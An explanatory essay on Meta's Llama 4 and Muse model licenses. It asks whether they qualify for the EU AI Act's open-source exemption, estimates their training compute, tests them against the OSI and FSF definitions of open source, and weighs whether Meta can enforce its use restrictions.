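The Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 requires a provider to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two requirements if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which are so capable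 that their failures could cause large-scale harm (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Their providers must also test for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that explain which licenses qualify for the exemption. A license does not qualify if it allows only research or noncommercial use, bans redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. A qualifying license may require credit for the author, and it may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and do not discriminate.

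The 700-million threshold is therefore enough to disqualify the Llama 4 license. Meta might defend its ban on weapons development as a safety term, but its ban on operating any heavy machinery would be harder to justify that way. The EU clause is also a problem, because a license that gives European developers no rights can hardly count as free and open in Europe. So Llama 4 does not get the exemption, even if it poses no systemic risk.

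### How much computation did Llama 4 take?

The Act presumes systemic risk when the training of a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word, or a small piece of an image. For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Parameters that the model does not use for a token add almost nothing, which is why the formula leaves them out.

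Meta's model card gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and about 22 trillion for Maverick. With 17 billion active parameters each, the estimates are:

- Scout: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations
- Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

Scout comes to about 40 percent of the threshold and Maverick to about 22 percent. The formula leaves out fine-tuning and some other work, but that work would have to use more compute than the main training run for Scout to exceed the threshold.

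Distillation makes the answer less certain. Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth, a larger model that it only previewed. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta reported more than 30 trillion training tokens for it, which implies at least 5 × 10^25 training operations. To provide targets for Maverick, Behemoth had to make predictions for Maverick's training text, at two operations per active parameter per token. For all 22 trillion tokens, that comes to 2 × (288 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold even without counting Maverick's own training.

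Meta said it produced most of these targets while training Behemoth anyway, so they required much less additional compute. The Act's preamble counts generating synthetic data toward a model's training compute, and Behemoth's predictions are at least similar to synthetic data. Maverick would probably stay below the threshold if regulators assigned the shared compute to Behemoth alone, but if they assigned all of it to Maverick, the Act would presume that the model poses systemic risk.

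Even so, the AI Act is a poor explanation for the clause. Meta let Europeans use the largest Llama 3.1 model, a text-only model with 405 billion parameters. Training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the Act's threshold. The Act makes no exception for text-only models, so the models Meta withheld from Europe were not its riskiest under the Act.

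The duties in Article 53 also did not begin until August 2, 2025, four months after the release of Llama 4, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The clause also does not clearly put Llama 4 outside the Act's scope. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can leave the provider's duties to whoever brings its model into the EU only if the developer has clearly excluded the model from the EU market, including from products sold there. Meta's FAQ expressly allows products that include Llama 4 to be sold in the EU.

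The Act may still have added to Meta's general unease about Europe. The clause covers the EU but not Norway, which fits the Act's territory in April 2025 better than the GDPR's. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta later refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and that its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was on the wrong path.

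### Do the Muse models exclude Europeans?

Muse Glimmer, released under Apache 2.0, does not exclude developers in the European Union. Meta has also brought the original Muse Spark to Europe, though without public weights. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which Article 53 requires, lists April 8, 2026 as the date Muse Spark entered the EU market. The model handles images, video and audio, and Meta trained it on public Facebook and Instagram posts, among other data. By that date, neither multimodality nor training on users' posts was keeping Meta's models out of Europe.

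The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Europeans are allowed to use Muse Spark Open. Meta's announcement mentions no exclusion and lists Nebius, a Dutch company, among the platforms that offer the model. A clause like Llama 4's would leave Nebius without rights under the public license. But Constantin reports that Meta has committed up to $27 billion to Nebius, so the two companies could easily have a separate agreement. The lack of an exclusion in the announcement is also weak evidence, because Meta put Llama 4's exclusion in the use policy, and Muse Spark Open has a use policy too.

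The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand evaluations and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Constantin argues that the open-source exemption suits Meta's practice of releasing weaker models and keeping the strongest closed. The exemption covers Glimmer if it poses no systemic risk, but it probably doesn't cover Muse Spark Open, because terms similar to that model's revenue test are disqualifying under the guidelines.

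Muse Spark Open may also be too large for the exemption. With 42 billion active parameters, it would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 40 trillion tokens. In its summary for Muse Spark, Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio, or more than 30 trillion in total. If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on the same data, a single pass would take at least 7.6 × 10^24 operations, and a third more data would bring it to the threshold.

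## Is a model released on these terms open source?

Llama 4 is not open source by either standard of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of the term. Meta's license breaks the OSI's rules for software because it limits who may use the models and for what. Meta has also withheld the training code and most information about the training data, both of which the OSI's newer standard for AI requires. Meta has nevertheless promoted Llama as open source, arguing that the term has no settled meaning for AI. That argument is a weak defense of the license's restrictions, though it is a reasonable response to the objection about data.

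### The software standard

*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains the ten criteria the OSI uses to judge software licenses. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group. The Llama 4 license breaks it twice, because the 700-million-user threshold shuts out the largest companies and the EU clause shuts out developers based in the European Union. The criterion has no exception for competitors or for companies that could easily afford to pay.

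Under criterion 6, a license may not restrict use "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. Meta's Acceptable Use Policy prohibits use in several fields, including military work, nuclear industries and the operation of critical infrastructure.

Meta's bans on illegal uses are another, less obvious problem. Someone who commits fraud with an open-source program breaks the law but not the license. The OSI lets licensors remind users of export controls, for instance, but not incorporate those controls into the license. Section 1(b)(iv) of the Llama 4 agreement makes compliance with all applicable laws, explicitly including trade laws, a term of the contract. If a government bans criticism of its leaders, a journalist there who drafts a critical article with Llama 4 arguably breaches the contract with Meta as well as the local law.

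The "Built with Llama" label and the naming rule are harder to judge. Criterion 4 lets a license require a different name for modified versions, so that people don't blame the original authors for someone else's changes. Meta does nearly the opposite by requiring other people's models to carry its brand. But the OSI has approved the Common Public Attribution License, which requires programs to display a credit, so the label might be acceptable on its own.

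### What the OSI and the Free Software Foundation concluded

The dispute began in July 2023, when Meta called Llama 2 open source. The OSI replied in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It cited criteria 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition and pointed to the license's user threshold and use policy. The OSI objected only to Meta calling the license open source, not to its wish to hold back competitors.

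The OSI argues against use restrictions on the grounds that nobody can predict what people will do with a technology. Linux, the open-source operating system, ended up in medical devices and rockets, for example. The OSI argued that Meta's bans on work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure could rule out uses that benefit society.

Others agreed that Llama 2 was not open source. Karen Sandler, who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, told The Register (2023), in *Metas Llama 2 is not open source*, that the user limit alone made the license non-free. In the same article, the analyst Stephen O'Grady asked readers to imagine that Linux was open source "unless you worked at Facebook". EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own models, praised Meta for its most permissive license yet but called the open-source label misinformation, in a post reproduced in The Decoder's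 *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* (2023).

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) reviewed the Llama 3.1 license in January 2025. Its standard is the four freedoms listed in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* The first, "freedom 0", is to run a program as you wish, for any purpose. The FSF told people not to use the Llama license or any software released under it, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025). It objected that Meta was claiming powers that belong to democratically elected lawmakers. A company that bans harassment in a license decides what counts as harassment, unless a court overrules it.

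The OSI endorsed that evaluation in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which covers the Llama 3 series. It also objected that Meta's newer licenses exclude "any persons in the European Union", but this overstates the restriction. The clause applies only to multimodal models, exempts end users, and does not appear in the Llama 3.1 license.

All of these objections also apply to Llama 4, because Meta kept the threshold, the use policy and the EU clause. The complaint about Europe is stronger for Llama 4, since it has no text-only model that European developers could use instead.

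### The AI standard

The software definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. A language model has no obvious equivalent. No person wrote its weights, and reading them reveals very little, but developers can change the model's behavior by fine-tuning them. The OSI spent about two years on the question and published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

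The Open Source Initiative starts from four freedoms that it adapted from the FSF's. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must release:

- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". This includes where all the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can get whatever is public or for sale.
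- **Code:** everything used to process the data and to train and run the system, under an OSI-approved license.
- **Parameters:** the weights, under terms that the OSI approves.

The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded project that records what developers disclose, last updated its entry for Llama 4 Maverick in September 2025. It found that Meta described the main training data only briefly, as a mix of public and licensed data and information from Meta's products, including Instagram and Facebook posts. For the fine-tuning data, it found only an assurance of quality. Meta's code repository contained code for running the model but none for training it, although the license lists "training-enabling code" among the things it covers. The Index credits Meta for its model card and its description of the architecture. It also notes that Meta published no research paper or datasheet, but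 the OSI doesn't require either.

To download the weights from Meta's page, users must accept the license and provide what the Index calls a large amount of personal information. These requirements conflict with the freedom to use the system without asking permission.

| What the AI definition requires | What Meta did for Llama 4 | Would a better license fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose, by anyone | Set a user threshold, banned listed uses, excluded EU developers | Yes |
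| Parameters under approved terms | Released the weights under its own license | Yes |
| Full information about the data | Described the main training data briefly and the fine-tuning data hardly at all | No |
| Code for data processing and training | Released only code for running the model | No |

If Meta reissued Scout and Maverick under Apache 2.0, a power company in Lyon could use them to run its grid. But nobody outside Meta could check whether the training data included questions from a test the models scored well on, or rebuild the models without the Instagram posts. Muse Glimmer is in roughly this position, since it has an Apache 2.0 license but users don't get all the ingredients that went into it, as Griffin and Wagner (2026) note in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*.

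Volunteers who tested the AI definition for the OSI found the same split. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI reports that Llama 2, Mixtral and Phi-2 failed, although Mixtral and Phi-2 had standard open-source licenses. BLOOM and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms. Five models passed, including OLMo, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia. The OSI says these results are not certifications, and it does not review individual AI systems.

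### Is the AI standard too weak?

Some critics think the OSI asks for too little, because a developer can meet its definition without releasing all the training data. The FSF wants developers to share "complete training inputs with every user", as quoted in Briefly's *FSF urges AI vendors to liberate LLMs*. It accepts that this is sometimes impossible. The FSF would call a system trained on personal medical records nonfree, but says using it might be ethically excusable, as quoted in slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that supports open-source offices in companies and governments. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether a training set must be public to respect users' rights, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade.

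The OSI replies that requiring the release of all training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, and a developer who may lawfully train on a text in one country may have no right to redistribute it in another. The OSI's rule therefore requires developers to release data that others may freely copy and share, but only to describe private data in detail. Another hospital could use that description to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients' records.

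This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for a general chatbot, whose developer may have other reasons to withhold details about its data. A developer facing a lawsuit like the one against Meta over pirated books has a strong incentive to describe its data vaguely, and outsiders can't easily verify a description without the data. Still, the full description the OSI asks for would tell outsiders far more than Meta has disclosed for Llama 4.

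The opposite complaint is that the standard is too strict. The OSPO Alliance's slides also summarize the arguments for this view, which are that developers have made thousands of new models from Llama without its training code, and that none of the top commercial releases meets the definition. The first argument is a good one, because most people who adapt a model only fine-tune it, and the weights are enough for that. But it excuses only the missing code and data, and doesn't help a developer in Lyon who has the weights but no right to use them.

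### Meta's defense

Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reports that when the OSI published its AI definition, a Meta spokesperson said there is "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions don't capture the complexity of current models. It adds that the OSI cannot stop anyone from using the term "open source."

Meta was right that people disagreed about what counts as open source AI, and the dispute over training data shows how much. But the OSI objected to Llama 2's license more than a year before the AI definition came out, citing rules against discrimination that have nothing to do with how a model works. The FSF also objects to Meta's license, though it disagrees with the OSI about training data.

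Mark Zuckerberg made a broader case in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, which had displaced closed rivals because so many people could improve it. He argued that developers want to fine-tune models on their own data, keep that data private, and avoid depending on a supplier that can change its prices or rules. On safety, he wrote that open models receive more scrutiny, and that large institutions with more computing power could keep smaller bad actors in check. He doubted that closing models would keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights.

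Most of those benefits come from having the weights, whether or not the OSI considers the license open source. A law firm can run Maverick on its own machines, keep its clients' files private, and avoid any price rise at OpenAI. The comparison with Linux is weaker, because nobody needs permission to use Linux on account of their size or location, and a company can sue over Linux without losing the right to run it.

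In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing risks from superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, he defended openness again in *The Future is for Everyone*, calling the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and arguing that the greater danger is a few institutions controlling superintelligence.

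The 700-million threshold fits this argument well, since it withholds Llama 4 only from companies that already have enormous reach, but the EU clause doesn't, because it excludes individual programmers and small start-ups. Zuckerberg also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes him as wanting to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Llama 2's license forbade distillation into other companies' language models, and Llama 4's allows it only under Meta's naming rule.

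Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticized the essay for treating AI safety as a matter of who holds power rather than whether people can control the systems they build. Wide distribution does not help if the model itself behaves dangerously, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

### Do the use restrictions make Llama safer?

The best argument for Meta's policy of forbidding certain uses is that a powerful tool should not come with permission to build weapons or run scams. Legitimate companies have lawyers who read licenses, and cloud providers can point to the policy when they cut off an abusive customer. The policy may also protect Meta. One Slashdot commenter suggested that it lets the company tell a court that a bully was not authorized to use the model, but another replied that the duty to obey the law and the indemnity clause already provide that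 protection.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers from Chinese institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the model to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions. Reuters learned of the project from a paper the researchers had published. It is unclear from the paper whether the army had put the tool into service.

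Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and violated its policy. It also said that a single, outdated model was unimportant given how much China was investing in AI. Both statements may well be true, but neither describes a way to stop the researchers, who already had the weights.

Days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies that work on defense and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the offer to allied governments. The Llama 4 policy, published the following April, still bans military use without mentioning any exception. In practice, the ban means that military users need Meta's permission, and the Chinese researchers used Llama without getting it.

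We can't learn much from this one case about whom the policy may have deterred, because a company that drops a planned weapons project after reading the terms won't publish a paper about it. Even so, the people most likely to comply are those who least need restraining. A power company that wants help with its grid will obey Meta's terms, but a criminal gang that writes malware already ignores much stronger laws.

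### What Meta can do after a download

To act on a violation, Meta first has to learn of it. Meta can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so it depends on tips, published papers and products that people can examine from the outside. Developers in general disclose little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies in 2023.

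Meta can terminate a violator's license, but it cannot delete the models remotely. It would have to sue in California to force the violator to delete them. Such a lawsuit is a real threat to a company with offices and customers in the United States, but little threat to a military academy in Beijing.

To collect damages for breach of contract, Meta would ordinarily have to prove a financial loss, which is hard when it gives the product away. Meta would also have no contract claim against someone who got the weights from a file-sharing site and never agreed to the license, unless a court accepts the clause that treats merely using the models as agreement.

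Copyright would give Meta stronger remedies, including against people who never accepted the license, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. Even if it does, many violations of the use policy might not infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that World of Warcraft players who used bots against the game's terms had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright. The ban on bots was not tied to any right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying. By that reasoning, someone who keeps distributing Scout after Meta terminates the license is probably an infringer if the weights are protected, while someone who uses a lawful copy to write fake reviews may only be in breach of contract.

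Meta has used copyright claims against Llama's distribution before. After the first LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a takedown notice against a project that helped people download them. Such a notice works on a large website that wants to stay within the law, but it doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

Deciding before release whether to publish the weights is the more effective control. In August 2026, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether releases meet them (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).
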